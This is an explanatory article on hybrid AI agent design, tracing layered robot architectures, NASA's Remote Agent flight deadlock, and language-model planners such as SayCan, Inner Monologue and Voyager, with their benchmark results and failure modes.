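# Hybrid AI agents: how a language-model planner works with fast controllers, learning modules and sub-agents

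## What a hybrid agent is and where the design came from

A hybrid agent is an AI system combining a slow component that reasons about a goal with at least one separate component that reacts quickly, learns from experience or does specialised work. Robot builders settled on the idea around 1990, and NASA flew a version of it on a spacecraft in 1999. In most hybrid agents of the 2020s, the slow component is a large language model, a neural network trained on a huge body of text to generate text. These agents range from humanoid robots to software that writes research reports.

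Suppose a household robot has to clear the table after dinner. Its *planner* decides what to do next, such as removing the glasses, then the plates, then the tablecloth. Each of these steps is a *subgoal*. The planner may need several seconds per decision, which is fast enough for choosing between glasses and plates but too slow when a glass starts to slip. The robot handles the slip with a *reactive module*, which maps the current situation directly to an action (grip tighter, stop, move left) without looking ahead. A *learning module* is any component whose behaviour changes with experience, through training or because it stores skills and lessons. In this robot, it might be the part that gets better at handling a wobbly salad bowl over time. The *orchestrator* assigns the work and, if something goes wrong, such as the bowl falling, decides whether to carry on, try again or make a new plan.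 Often the planner is also the orchestrator.

Software-only hybrid agents have the same parts, except for the arms. Their orchestrator may give a job, such as finding the dishwasher's manual, to a *sub-agent*, which is another language-model agent with its own tools and context (the text it works from). The *interface* is whatever passes between two components. It can be a sentence, a tool call (a structured request to another program), an image, a waypoint in space, or a *latent vector*, which is a list of numbers inside a neural network that carries information but can't be read as words.

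Lassiter and Bent (2026) complain in *Defining AI Agents* that the word "agent" still has no standard definition, but they find three common kinds of agent architecture in the literature: deliberative (it reasons over a model of the world), reactive (it responds by rule, without such a model) and hybrid.

### Why planning and reacting need each other

A robot's plan can stop matching the world around it. *On Three-Layer Architectures* (Gat, 1998), a short history by one of the people who built these robots, describes two ways this happens. Somebody can move a glass while the planner is still computing how to fetch it. Or one step can have a different result from the one planned, and the robot carries on with the remaining steps in a situation they were never meant for. Gat calls the usual symptom "running researcher syndrome", because somebody has to chase the robot to press the emergency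 stop.

The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, in its chapter on agent architectures, calls it a bad design to use one reasoning engine for everything, including the fast work. This is because such an engine is too slow, and slow reasoning about complex goals is hard to reconcile with the quick reactions needed to avoid an obstacle.

A robot with only reflexes has the opposite problem. Gat's example is a robot that steers by sonar. Sometimes the sound pulse glances off a smooth wall and never comes back, so the reading shows open space and the robot, with no memory of earlier readings, drives into a wall it detected a moment before. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (Nowaczyk, 2025) adds the case where the same observation calls for different actions depending on something out of view. A reflex that clears every half-full glass within reach works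 at the end of dinner, but at the start it takes away someone's drink.

According to Nowaczyk, hybrids usually fail because the layers are poorly coordinated, and less often because either layer performs badly. For example, it may be unclear which layer has authority, or there may be no rule for when one should hand over to the other. This claim is a judgement rather than a count of cases, but the history gives it some support.

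### From sense-plan-act to three layers

Until the mid-1980s, the standard robot design was sense-plan-act, a one-way chain of three systems. The sensing system turned raw readings into a model of the world, the planner used that model and a goal to make a plan, and the execution system carried the plan out. Researchers put nearly all their effort into modelling and planning because carrying out a finished plan seemed uninteresting, like running a finished program.

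Brooks (1985), in *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot*, an MIT memo that came out as a journal paper the next year, cut the problem the other way. Brooks proposed a stack of control layers, each adding a kind of behaviour. Level 0 avoids contact with objects. Level 1 wanders about without hitting things, and level 2 heads for distant places that look reachable. The list runs up to level 7, where the robot reasons about how objects behave and changes its plans to suit. The builder debugs the bottom layer thoroughly and then never alters it. A higher layer can read the data of the layer below and replace some of it with its own, and the lower layer goes on running regardless. Brooks named this the *subsumption architecture*. Its attraction is that when a high layer produces nothing in time, the low ones still do something sensible. (The memo itself demonstrated the scheme on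 a simulated robot.)

Subsumption robots were soon moving quickly around the laboratory while sense-plan-act robots were still computing. The high point was Herbert, a robot built to fetch soda cans in an office, but Gat knew of no record that it had ever completed a retrieval without a mistake. One likely reason is that the upper layers connect directly to the internal workings of the lower ones, so a small change at the bottom can force a redesign of everything above. Gat was promoting a competing architecture, which may have biased the assessment, but the complaint about redesign came from other engineers who had tried subsumption.

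Two small robots built around 1990, Tooth and Rocky III, did better by having the higher layers advise the lower ones instead of overriding them. They fetched objects reliably over dozens of trials, but someone had to rewrite the program to give them a different task.

Several groups then proposed much the same remedy at about the same time, a layer in the middle. Gat traces the earliest description to James Firby's 1989 doctoral thesis at Yale. The bottom layer is a *controller*, a reactive module with a small library of behaviours such as following a wall. The top layer is a *deliberator*, which does anything slow, mainly planning. The middle layer is a *sequencer*, which picks the behaviour that should run now, supplies its settings and responds when the result is not what was intended. Gat bases the argument for exactly three layers on memory. The controller keeps almost none, the sequencer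 stores information about the past, and the deliberator makes predictions about the future.

The early designs differed over which layer was in control. In 3T, which grew out of Firby's work, the planner produced plans and the sequencer carried them out. In Gat's ATLANTIS, the sequencer was in control and called the planner when needed. Gat also set a rule that behaviours in the bottom layer should "fail cognizantly". Engineers can't build a robot behaviour that never fails, but they can try to build one that always detects its own failure, so that the layers above can respond.

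The robot Alfred is an example of how the layers work together. Alfred, a cylinder a foot across with a ring of sonars, entered a 1993 contest in which robots had to find their position in a maze and deliver coffee. The controller turned the robot away from obstacles on either side. It had no basis for turning left or right when an obstacle was dead ahead, so the sequencer chose the direction. The sequencer also followed walls and recorded the turns. The deliberator compared that record with a map until only one position fitted, then searched for a route. Gat described the planning as trivial, but Alfred was the only robot to finish the event, with a human announcing when the coffeepot was near.

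### Remote Agent on Deep Space 1

NASA launched the Deep Space 1 probe in October 1998 to test new technology, including a hybrid agent called Remote Agent. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) gives the team's own account. A mission manager picked the goals for the coming period and passed them to the planner with the spacecraft's projected state. The planner returned a schedule of activities with flexible timing. A component called the executive broke the activities down into commands, sent them to the flight software and monitored progress. A fault-diagnosis component, Livingstone, compared the commands with the incoming data, inferred the hardware's state and, on request, recommended one recovery action. If no recovery or alternative method worked, the executive dropped the plan, tried to put the spacecraft into a safe state and requested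 a new plan.

Remote Agent took control on the morning of 17 May 1999. The team simulated a fault, a camera switch stuck in the "on" position, and the software handled it as designed. When the plan failed, the planner produced another one that left the camera on. At around seven the next morning, the ion engine was still firing when Remote Agent should have shut it down, because the executive had stopped partway through the plan. Everything else was healthy. The engineers used the executive's low-level commands to collect what information they could, ended the run with about 70% of the objectives met, and found the cause by late afternoon.

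Two threads of the executive (strands of one program that run side by side) were in a deadlock, each waiting for a signal that only the other could send. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, prints the faulty loop. The thread checks a counter to see whether a new event has come in, and if none has, it sleeps until one does. If an event arrives after the check but before the thread goes to sleep, the thread misses it and sleeps anyway. The other thread is waiting for a signal from this one, so neither can continue. The fix is to put the check and the sleep together in a *critical section*, a stretch of code that the scheduler may not interrupt.

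The gap is tiny, so ordinary testing was unlikely to hit it. The bug did not appear in about 3,000 earlier runs on the ground, according to *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999), a press release from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory.

People at NASA had met this error before. In the spring of 1997, Havelund and colleagues examined part of the executive with SPIN, a *model checker*. A model checker tries every order in which parallel processes can interleave and reports any that breaks a stated rule, whereas a test run tries only the order that happens to occur. It needs a simplified model of the program, which took about twelve person-weeks to build and reduced some 3,000 lines of Lisp to 500 lines in SPIN's own language. The check found five errors, four of them genuine concurrency errors. One of those four was the same gap between check and sleep, in a different part of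 the executive.

The 1997 exercise missed the bug because it was a trial of the method, without the mandate or staff to cover the whole executive, and the programmers wrote the code that failed in flight after the trial had ended. When the deadlock happened, Havelund and colleagues tested whether they could find the bug over a weekend from the source code, without talking to the people who had already found it. They began on a Friday afternoon, extracted about 700 suspicious lines, and by Sunday had found the deadlock with a model checker. The result was impressive, but the test wasn't really blind, because some of them recognised the pattern from 1997, which they write helped greatly.

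The mission's managers chose not to send up the corrected code because nobody had tested it enough. They judged a repeat unlikely and had Remote Agent run a new six-hour scenario on the Friday, which met the remaining objectives. During that run, according to Nayak and colleagues, some supporting software failed to confirm a change in the engine's state, Remote Agent correctly stopped the start-up sequence, and its internal model of the spacecraft then no longer matched the spacecraft's actual state. The mismatch did no harm. It is a mild case of *error propagation*, in which a mistake passes from one component to others that treat it as correct.

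*Failure attribution* means working out which component caused a run to fail, and at which step. Here it took less than a day. The engineers had telemetry and could query the executive while it was stuck, which gave them a partial *trace*. A trace is the stored record of what each component received, produced and did. The components also had narrow jobs and code that a person could read line by line. The deadlock fits Nowaczyk's point about coordination, but one level lower than he has in mind, because the two parts that failed to coordinate were both inside the executive.

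### The loop that current systems share

Researchers now describe hybrid agents with notation borrowed from *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999). The paper is about reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward. Sutton, Precup and Singh wanted to treat a long course of action as a single choice, which they called an *option*. An option has three parts: a set of states in which it may start, a policy π that picks the actions while it runs, and a termination condition β that gives, for each state, the probability that the option ends there. For an option called "open the door", the starting states are those with a door present, the policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and the termination condition is that the door is open. An option may also time out. A higher policy chooses an option and, when it ends, chooses the next.

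Hu, Shridhar and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies*, fit current robots into this scheme. Their planner is a *vision-language model* (VLM), which takes images and text and produces text. Their executor is a *vision-language-action model* (VLA), which takes images and an instruction and produces robot movements. With I for the user's instruction, o for what the cameras and memory supply, l for the subgoal and a for a movement, the parts are:

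- the planner, π_VLM(l | o, I), which picks a subgoal;
- the executor, π_VLA(a | o, l), which picks movements for that subgoal;
- the *trigger*, β(o, t), which decides when control returns to the planner.

Put together, they give the behaviour of the whole system:

π(a | o, I) = ∫ π_VLA(a | o, l) π_VLM(l | o, I) dl

In words, the chance of a movement is the chance that the executor makes it under a particular subgoal, averaged over all the subgoals the planner might issue. In practice, the planner issues one subgoal and the executor follows it until the trigger fires, because running the big model for every movement would take too long.

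The newer loop has no counterpart to the older design's set of permitted starting states, so its formula allows a planner to issue "open the door" in a room without a door. Confusingly, the letter *I* stood for this set in the older design.

For example, *LADDER* (2026), a set of standard tests for robots that handle objects, uses the instruction "put the carrot and the spoon on the plate". The planner looks at the camera image and writes the first subgoal, "put the carrot on the plate". The executor then picks a movement five times a second to reach for the carrot, close the gripper, lift, carry and open the gripper. It has no built-in way to decide when to stop, so the trigger has to stop it. The trigger can be a timer, which one *LADDER* configuration sets to 27 movements, or a little over five seconds. It can also be a rule that fires when the gripper opens after being closed for a long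 time. A vision-language model then checks a new image to see whether the carrot is on the plate. If it is, the next subgoal is "put the spoon on the plate". If not, the robot tries the carrot again.

*LADDER* sorts robot systems by how they make four decisions, all of which appear in that scene. The *plan* can be a full list of subgoals at the start, or just the next step each time. The *trigger* determines when control returns to the orchestrator. *Verification* checks that the subgoal was achieved. *Recovery* determines what happens next: advance, retry or replan. The trigger can fire even when the subgoal has failed, so verification is a separate decision. Suppose the carrot slips out of the gripper halfway to the plate and the gripper then opens on nothing. The gripper has still closed and opened, so the gripper rule fires as it would after a success. Without verification, the orchestrator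 moves on to the spoon while the carrot is still on the table.

Remote Agent made all four decisions too. Its planner made the plan, its executive and Livingstone monitored the outcome of each command, and the planner made a new plan when they could not repair a failure. A robot's competence now depends more on this loop. *Addressing the Orchestration Gap in Generalist Robots via Physical Agency* (2026) defines the *orchestration gap* as the rise in success rate when the same controller, with no further training, receives its commands through such a loop instead of receiving the whole instruction at once. Hu and colleagues found that a naively designed loop achieves much less of this gain than a carefully designed one.

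### What a language model changes

Botti (2025), in *Agentic AI and Multiagentic*, argues that most of what the industry sells as "agentic AI" is decades-old agent research under a new name. Botti does grant one real advance, which is that a language model can break almost any instruction into steps, while older agents relied on a fixed library of plans written by programmers. Remote Agent's planner worked from constraints that engineers had written for one spacecraft, so it could not have planned how to clear a table.

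The drawback of that flexibility is that the planner's mistakes are harder to notice. In the months before the flight, the most common fault that Nayak and colleagues found in Remote Agent's planner was that it searched too long and ran out of time. In their last round of tests, they estimated that it would fail to produce a plan for about 0.5% of possible starting times. A wrong constraint could still have produced a wrong plan, but the typical failure was visible because no plan arrived. A language model nearly always returns an answer. Its planning ability comes from training rather than from rules an engineer can inspect, and a plan that relies on a dishwasher the kitchen doesn't have reads as smoothly as a good one. The vision-language models in *LADDER* split instructions into correct steps up to 93.1% of the time but scored at most 70.8% on keeping track of the scene. A planner that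 has lost track of the carrot will give a wrong order that still looks clear and sensible.

The order is also free text, so the executor has to interpret it. A learned controller's *steerability* is how reliably it follows instructions, including when the wording changes. This wasn't a concern when the executive took its activities from a fixed vocabulary. Nowaczyk proposes putting ordinary software between the model and the world to require messages in a fixed format, limit what each tool may do, and automatically refuse anything that breaks the rules. This catches malformed and forbidden orders, but it does much less to stop a mistaken order that is well formed and permitted.

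Model checking still works for only part of a hybrid agent. SPIN needs a finite and fairly small set of states, which a planner that can write any sentence does not have. The queues, signals and other code around the planner are still ordinary code that can deadlock, as such code did in 1999, so they are still worth checking.

Gat's rule that controllers should fail cognizantly has held up worst. Controllers in the 1990s were supposed to detect their own failures and report them to the layer above. A typical learned controller does neither, and keeps producing movements even after the gripper has dropped the carrot. The orchestrator now has to detect the failure, and it is often the same model that wrote the plan.

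## SayCan: a language model's choices weighted by what the robot can do

A learned controller often can't detect its own failures, but training can produce an estimate, before the controller starts, of how likely it is to succeed. SayCan, a kitchen robot system that Google built with the robot company Everyday Robots, used such estimates to keep a language model's plans within the robot's abilities. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) introduces the problem with a spilled drink. A language model asked for help may suggest a vacuum cleaner, which is no use if the kitchen doesn't have one or the robot has never learned to use it. SayCan's planner, Google's language model PaLM, was especially prone to this because it received only text and no images of the kitchen.

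### The rule and the loop

SayCan's planner chooses from a fixed list of skills. Each skill has a controller that carries it out, a short description such as "pick up the sponge", and a function that estimates the skill's chance of success in the robot's current situation. Ahn and colleagues call this function an *affordance function*, after psychologist James Gibson's term for what an environment lets a creature do.

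The language model doesn't write the plan. Language models assign probabilities to possible continuations of a text, so the software can write out the user's request, try each skill's description as the next step, and read off its probability. It multiplies that number by the estimated chance of success and picks the skill with the highest product:

π* = argmax_π p(c_π | s, ℓ_π) · p(ℓ_π | i)

In this formula, i is the instruction, s is the current state, ℓ_π is the description of skill π, and c_π is the event that the skill succeeds. Multiplying makes sense if a skill that fails does nothing for the task and a skill that succeeds helps with a probability equal to the language model's score. The second assumption is doubtful because the score is the probability of a text, and it changes with the wording. Ahn and colleagues warn that even using "a" in place of "an" in a skill's name can cause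 problems.

The chance of success comes from a *value function*, trained by reinforcement learning to predict the total reward that will follow from a given situation. The reward is 1 if the skill succeeds and 0 if it doesn't, so the expected reward is 1 × P(success) + 0 × P(failure), which equals the probability of success.

In an invented example, somebody has spilled a drink and no sponge is in sight. The language model gives "pick up the sponge" a score of 0.45 and "find a sponge" 0.40, so on those scores alone the robot would try to pick up a sponge. The feasibility estimates are 0.05 for picking one up and 0.90 for finding one. Multiplying each language score by its feasibility estimate gives 0.0225 and 0.36, so the robot goes to find a sponge.

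When that skill ends, the software adds "find a sponge" to the text as step 1 and scores the whole list again. The camera now shows a sponge, so the feasibility estimate for picking it up rises, and the language model also assigns a high probability to picking it up as step 2. The process repeats until "done" scores highest. Because "done" has a fixed feasibility of 0.1, the robot stops only when the language model rates it more than ten times as probable as any skill with a feasibility of 1.

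The prompt also contains 17 example requests with their plans. In a text-only simulation of 50 instructions, the planner produced a correct and properly finished plan for 10% of them without any examples and for 88% with all 17.

### Where the feasibility numbers came from

In the main experiment, only the skills for picking things up had a learned estimate. The raw estimates mostly ran from 0.2 to 0.5, and the team rescaled that range to 0–1. The score for going somewhere depended on distance, on a scale of up to 100 metres, so presumably everything in a kitchen scored close to 1. Putting an object down always scored 1, because the team reasoned that the language model would already place it after picking up. The robot was also given the objects' locations in advance, so "find a sponge" meant driving to a stored position.

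The success estimates for picking also came from different controllers than the ones that moved the arm. The team trained one set of controllers to imitate 68,000 demonstrations, which operators had recorded over 11 months with a fleet of ten robots. It trained a second set by reinforcement learning in simulation, and this set supplied the value functions that SayCan used to weight the language model's choices. The imitating controllers moved the arm because they were better at the movements. The products are best read as a way of ranking skills, and a product of 0.36 doesn't mean that the step will help 36% of the time.

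### The kitchen experiment

Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan on 101 instructions with 15 objects and five known locations. The instructions ranged from "let go of the coke can" to requests that needed ten or more steps, and some came from crowd workers and kitchen users. The robot worked in a real office kitchen and in the mock version of it where it had learned its skills. Three people judged whether each plan suited the instruction, and three judged whether the robot had done the job. Each judgement required two of the three to agree.

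| Version | Correct plan | Job done |
|---|---|---|
| SayCan, mock kitchen | 84% | 74% |
| SayCan, real kitchen | 81% | 60% |
| Language scores only, no value functions | 67% | not tested |
| Model writes steps freely, software matches each to the nearest skill | 74% | not tested |
| Whole instruction given straight to the controller | no plan | 0% |

Without the feasibility scores, SayCan produced 17 fewer correct plans across 101 instructions. The largest drop was in a group of 11 instructions that tested whether SayCan took account of the current situation, for example by starting with the coke can already in the robot's hand. SayCan planned seven of these correctly, and the version without feasibility scores planned two. When an instruction spelled out every step, the scores made no difference. The paper's introduction describes SayCan's performance as nearly double that of the ungrounded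 versions, which is too generous. SayCan roughly halved the share of wrong plans, from 33% to 16%, but only compared with the weaker of the two ungrounded versions. Since the team tested those versions on planning alone, the experiment doesn't show how many more jobs the robot finished because of the scores.

SayCan planned about as well in the real kitchen, but the arm carried out tasks less reliably there. For instructions that spelled out the steps, such as "pick up the apple and move it to the trash", SayCan planned correctly for 93% of them in both kitchens, but the share of tasks completed fell from 87% to 47% in the real one.

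SayCan keeps its planner separate from the robot's skills, so a better language model can improve results without any change to the skills. Replacing PaLM with FLAN, a smaller Google language model, lowered the share of correct plans from 84% to 70% and of finished jobs from 74% to 61%.

Another advantage is that each decision produces a language-model score and a feasibility estimate for every skill, so a person can see which one led to a wrong step. Ahn and colleagues attributed 65% of the planning errors to the language model and 35% to the feasibility estimates. On long tasks, the language model typically chose "done" too early, for instance after bringing one of two objects. It also had trouble with "not", as in a request for a snack that isn't an apple. The team improved this by having the model write a short explanation of the request before scoring the skills. Few later systems make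 it this easy to trace a failure, though the scores only explain why SayCan chose a step and can't explain physical failures such as the arm dropping a can.

### Where the rule fails

The planner chooses from a fixed list, so it never selects a skill the robot lacks, but the robot can do nothing outside that list. The team had trained 551 skills but left many off the list, some because they were too unreliable and others because they are rarely part of a longer task. Ahn and colleagues regard the range and quality of the skills as the system's main bottleneck.

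They also showed how to add skills to the list, using drawers as the example. Each new skill needs a controller, a feasibility function and an example in the prompt. For drawers, the feasibility function was a hand-written rule that counted every drawer skill as possible whenever the robot stood next to the drawer. SayCan planned all 21 trials correctly but completed only a third of them. It usually failed because the robot didn't open the drawer wide enough or close it fully. An accurate estimate of the chance of success would have been far lower than the rule's, but it might not have helped much, since the list had no other way to open a drawer.

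Learned estimates can be wrong too. *PaLM-E* (Driess, Xia and colleagues, 2023) tested how well the value functions predicted whether a skill was possible in a given kitchen scene. They scored 0.63 on F1, a measure that penalises both false alarms and missed cases and has a maximum of 1. The PaLM-E model, a version of PaLM that takes in images as well as text, scored 0.91 in its best variant. The test is a bit harsh on SayCan, because it turned numbers that SayCan uses only as weights into yes-or-no answers. It is less clear how much worse the estimates get in an unfamiliar room. SayCan's planning score fell by only three points in the real kitchen, but the robot had trained in a copy of that kitchen.

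Even perfect feasibility estimates wouldn't be enough for some tasks, because they cover only what the robot can do right now. Suppose a red block has to go at the bottom of a stack. A blue block may be just as easy to pick up, so the feasibility scores don't favor starting with the red one, and a language model that can't see the table may not favor it either. Driess and colleagues gave SayCan perfect feasibility information on two simulated planning tasks with objects to grasp and stack, and it succeeded 38.7% and 33.3% of the time. The best version of PaLM-E succeeded 82.5% and 76.2% of the time. However, PaLM-E had trained on 320 examples of each task, while SayCan normally uses a language model without such training, so SayCan's low scores are more informative than the size of the gap.

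SayCan's most serious weakness is that it doesn't check whether its steps worked. A skill ends when its controller outputs a "terminate" action, and the software then adds the step to the text even if it failed. Suppose the gripper closes beside the sponge. The text still lists "pick up the sponge" as step 2, so the language model gives a high score to bringing it to the user. Driving there is feasible, and putting the sponge down always gets a feasibility score of 1. The robot could cross the kitchen with an empty hand, open it in front of the user and finish. The value function may still rate picking up the sponge as possible, but this can't help much once the language model gives that step a low score.

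### Inner Monologue

Inner Monologue, a 2022 follow-up by several of the same researchers, dealt with this by also recording in the text what had happened. After a step, the software can add a sentence from a success detector, a description of the objects in view, or a person's answer to a question. The language model then continues from the longer text and needs no further training. In the sponge example, the text would record that the pick-up had failed, and the most likely continuation would be another attempt. The feedback significantly raised the share of instructions that the robots completed in simulated tabletop tasks, real tabletop tasks and long tasks in a kitchen.

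The method depends on accurate reports, because the language model receives no other information about whether a step failed. If the detector wrongly reports a success, the model gets no sign of the failure, as in SayCan. Detectors of the time varied widely in accuracy. On failure detection in the kitchen, Driess and colleagues measured an F1 score of 0.65 for an ordinary image-and-text model adapted to the job, 0.89 for a specialised method and up to 0.91 for PaLM-E.

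### What later systems kept

Both systems are no longer in use, but later systems keep most of Inner Monologue's approach. The robots in *LADDER* work through a task one subgoal at a time, and several of them check a camera image after each step and retry the step if it failed. Hu and colleagues also tested a success detector as one of the triggers for returning control to the planner.

SayCan's scored list has mostly fallen out of use. PaLM-E dropped the separate feasibility filter in 2023. It generated the next step directly from the camera image, with nothing to block an impossible one. Its training data for kitchen planning included 2,912 recorded SayCan runs, so it may have learned some of the filter's feasibility judgments from those examples. Driess and colleagues evaluated its kitchen planning only qualitatively, so there is no success rate to compare with SayCan's. Many current planners,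 such as the one in Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics, write free-form instructions for a general controller. Others call motion tools directly, choosing from a fixed list as SayCan did but without feasibility scores.

Feasibility is harder to judge when a controller accepts any sentence, because there is no list of what it can do. In *Learning Affordances at Inference-Time for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Shah, Chen and colleagues (2025) present LITEN, a system whose planner learns what the controller can do by trying. LITEN makes a plan and runs it on a robot arm. A vision-language model then compares images from before and after each step and records whether it worked, what happened instead and why. These notes are added to the planner's prompt for the next attempt. In one case, the planner told the controller to put a green cube on a plate, and the controller moved a can of green beans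 there instead. The next plan asked for the can, which suited the task equally well.

In tests on three tasks, with ten trials per task and up to five attempts per trial, LITEN's success rate rose with each attempt. A planner without the notes almost never succeeded, even on later attempts. The drawback is that the robot has to fail before it can improve, which is less acceptable with a full glass than with blocks. LITEN also sometimes drew the wrong lesson. It attributed a clumsy movement to the wording of the instruction and asked for the block to go "directly on top of the center", or it kept returning to a step that had worked once by luck. It also had trouble with the order of steps. In one run the robot placed a cylinder on a sponge and then an egg on the same sponge, which knocked the cylinder off. Both steps had succeeded when carried out, so estimates for single steps, whether from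 notes or from a value function, would not have prevented the accident.

Value functions are still used, but for smaller choices. *V-VLAPS* (2026) simulates several short bursts of movement that a controller might make next and adds a learned value for the situation each one leads to. SayCan scored a named skill by its chance of success, whereas this method scores where a movement leaves the robot, so it can favour a move that makes the next one easier. It needs a simulator that reproduces the scene, and the experiments tested it only in simulation, where the same movement always has the same result.

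## Voyager: a planner that stores the skills it writes

SayCan's list of skills grew only when engineers added to it. Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, extends its own list by writing a short program for each new task and keeping the programs that work. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) built it on GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest language model at the time, without retraining the model. The agent's learning module is its library of stored programs, which holds everything it learns.

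Minecraft has no set goal, but progress depends on making better tools. A player needs a wooden pickaxe to mine stone, a stone one to mine iron and an iron one to mine diamonds. Voyager receives the state of the game as text, not images. The text lists the agent's inventory, health and position, and the blocks and creatures nearby.

### One skill, from proposal to reuse

Voyager splits the planner's job among three GPT-4 components. One proposes the next task, one writes the code, and a critic judges the result. Ready-made control routines, such as `mineBlock` and `craftItem`, handle the walking, digging and crafting.

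Wang and colleagues print the skill `mineCobblestone` in full. A skill like this starts with the first component, which receives the agent's current state and its past successes and failures, then proposes a task such as "Mine 8 cobblestone". The task should be new but not too hard, and the critic has to be able to check it from text, which rules out most building tasks.

In this example, the second component writes a JavaScript program that checks whether the agent has a wooden pickaxe and, if not, calls an older skill, `craftWoodenPickaxe`. The program then looks for stone and mines eight blocks. If it crashes or an ingredient is missing, the error message goes into the prompt for the next try.

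After the program runs, the critic receives the task and the agent's state. It outputs whether the task succeeded, along with advice if it failed. After four failed tries, the agent moves on to another task.

If the critic passes the program, the cheaper model GPT-3.5 writes a description of it. Another model turns the description into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and the library stores the program under it. When the agent gets a later task, such as making a furnace out of cobblestone, GPT-3.5 suggests how to do it. The software then retrieves the five skills that best match the suggestion and the latest feedback from the game, and the new program can call any of them. In a test on 309 samples, the right skill was among the five 96.5% of the time. Skills soon depend on other skills. For example, a program printed in the paper for smelting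 iron calls `craftFurnace` when the agent has no furnace.

### What the critic and the library contribute

Wang and colleagues ran each agent three times, with up to 160 rounds of code-writing per run. Voyager collected 63 different items on average, 3.3 times as many as AutoGPT, the best of the three other agents. It made its first iron tool after 21 rounds, compared with 135 for AutoGPT, and was the only agent to make a diamond tool, which it did in one of its three runs. The comparison somewhat favors Voyager because the other agents were general designs for text tasks that the team had adapted to Minecraft, and their only instruction was to explore and get as many items as possible.

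The team also removed parts of Voyager one at a time. Without the critic, it found 73% fewer items. That version couldn't tell when a task was done, so it spent four rounds on every task, and some of the drop probably comes from wasted rounds. When Voyager picked its next task at random, it found 93% fewer items, because many tasks came up before it had the tools for them.

Without the skill library, Voyager made wooden and stone tools about as quickly as with it, but it needed 29 rounds to reach iron instead of 21, never reached diamond, and tended to stall late in the run. The team then put the agent in a new world with an empty inventory and gave it four unfamiliar tasks. The table shows the average number of rounds it needed, with successful attempts out of three in brackets.

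| Task | Voyager | Voyager without its library | AutoGPT with Voyager's library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond pickaxe | 19 (3) | 36 (2) | 39 (1) |
| Golden sword | 18 (3) | 30 (3) | 30 (1) |
| Lava bucket | 21 (3) | 27 (3) | none (0) |
| Compass | 18 (3) | 26 (3) | 30 (2) |

AutoGPT solved none of these tasks without the library, so the stored programs were of some use even to a different agent. For Voyager, the library mostly saved time, since the version without it succeeded in 11 of 12 attempts. These results are from 2023, and language models now write code so much better that the figures are a poor guide to what a library would add today.

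### How a faulty skill outlives its run

In SayCan, a false entry such as "pick up the sponge" disappears when the task ends. In Voyager, a faulty program stays in the skill library if it passes the critic, which checks only the agent's final state. This is a weaker check than testing the program. In one example from the critic's prompt, rotten flesh in the inventory counts as proof that the agent killed a zombie. If the flesh was left over from an earlier fight, a program that kills nothing would pass. Wang and colleagues also report the opposite error, in which the critic sometimes failed to recognise spider string as a sign that the agent had beaten a spider.

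One of the skills printed in the paper, `craftWoodenPlanks`, has a fault of this kind. The program checks the inventory for a log and records which type it finds. If there is no log, it collects one but doesn't check the inventory again, so it crashes when it tries to make planks with no log type recorded. If the agent already has a log, the faulty code doesn't run, so the program makes the planks and the critic finds no failure.

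Suppose `mineCobblestone` calls `craftWoodenPickaxe`, which calls `craftWoodenPlanks`. If the agent has logs whenever Voyager writes and checks these skills, all three enter the library. Later, the agent starts in a new world with nothing and has to mine cobblestone. It runs `mineCobblestone`, but the chain of calls reaches `craftWoodenPlanks` with no logs available, and the job stops with an error about planks.

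GPT-4 gets the error message and may work around the problem, for instance by collecting a log first. The current task can then succeed, but the faulty skill stays in the library and can break later programs that depend on it. A crash is relatively easy to diagnose, because the error can be traced through the code. The zombie program would finish without an error, and a later skill that relied on it would fail for no obvious reason.

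### Skills written by people and by models

The skill library has since become a common part of software agents, usually in a looser form. An "Agent Skill", a format Anthropic introduced in October 2025, is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts. In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) counted about two million such skills in public collections. They also tested skills on 87 tasks from fields such as finance, science and software engineering. Skills supplied by human contributors raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5% across 18 combinations of a model and the software that runs it.

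For three of those combinations, the team also had the model write its own skills. The model wrote them in one session without solving the task, then tried to solve the task with them in a second session.

| Agent and model | No skills | Model's own skills | Human-supplied skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

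The models did worse with their own skills than with none. With Claude Code, this was partly because writing the skills sometimes used up the effort needed for the task. With Codex and Gemini, 10 of the 12 runs that the team examined never opened the skills. That explains the lack of gain, but an unopened file shouldn't make an agent worse, so the size of the loss is still partly unexplained. In an earlier version of the benchmark, self-written skills lowered scores by only 1.3 points on average, according to *SoK* (2026), a survey of the field.

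In one case, an agent did open its skill and trusted it too much. The skill stated that a 3D scan was in millimetres and included a script to convert the units. Both runs used the script without question and gave a mass that was off by a factor of a thousand, with every other step correct. (The benchmark's maintainers later changed the test to accept the millimetre reading too, so the unquestioning reuse is clearer than the error.)

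SkillsBench did not test Voyager's method, because its models wrote their skills before trying the task and nothing checked those skills. In *SkillFlow*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing it. Their agents worked through 20 families of eight or nine related tasks, got feedback after each task, and could add, rewrite or delete skills before the next. Of 11 models, six improved, one stayed the same and four got worse. Claude Opus 4.6 gained the most, from 62.7% to 71.1%. GPT-5.3 Codex used its stored skills more often than any other model, on 85% of tasks, but its score fell by six points. Four models' scores changed by only one task out of 166, so the library made practically no difference for them.

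*VeriHarness* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for skills that are instructions for checking an agent's work. A model that started with an empty library and learned from graded failures wrote better skills than the human-written set. Its library raised scores by 11.0 points on one benchmark and 5.7 on another, compared with having no skills. Starting from the human-written skills and improving them worked better still. It probably helped that, unlike in SkillsBench, the model had real failures to learn from, and a new version of the library replaced the old one only if it scored at least as well on a set of development tasks.

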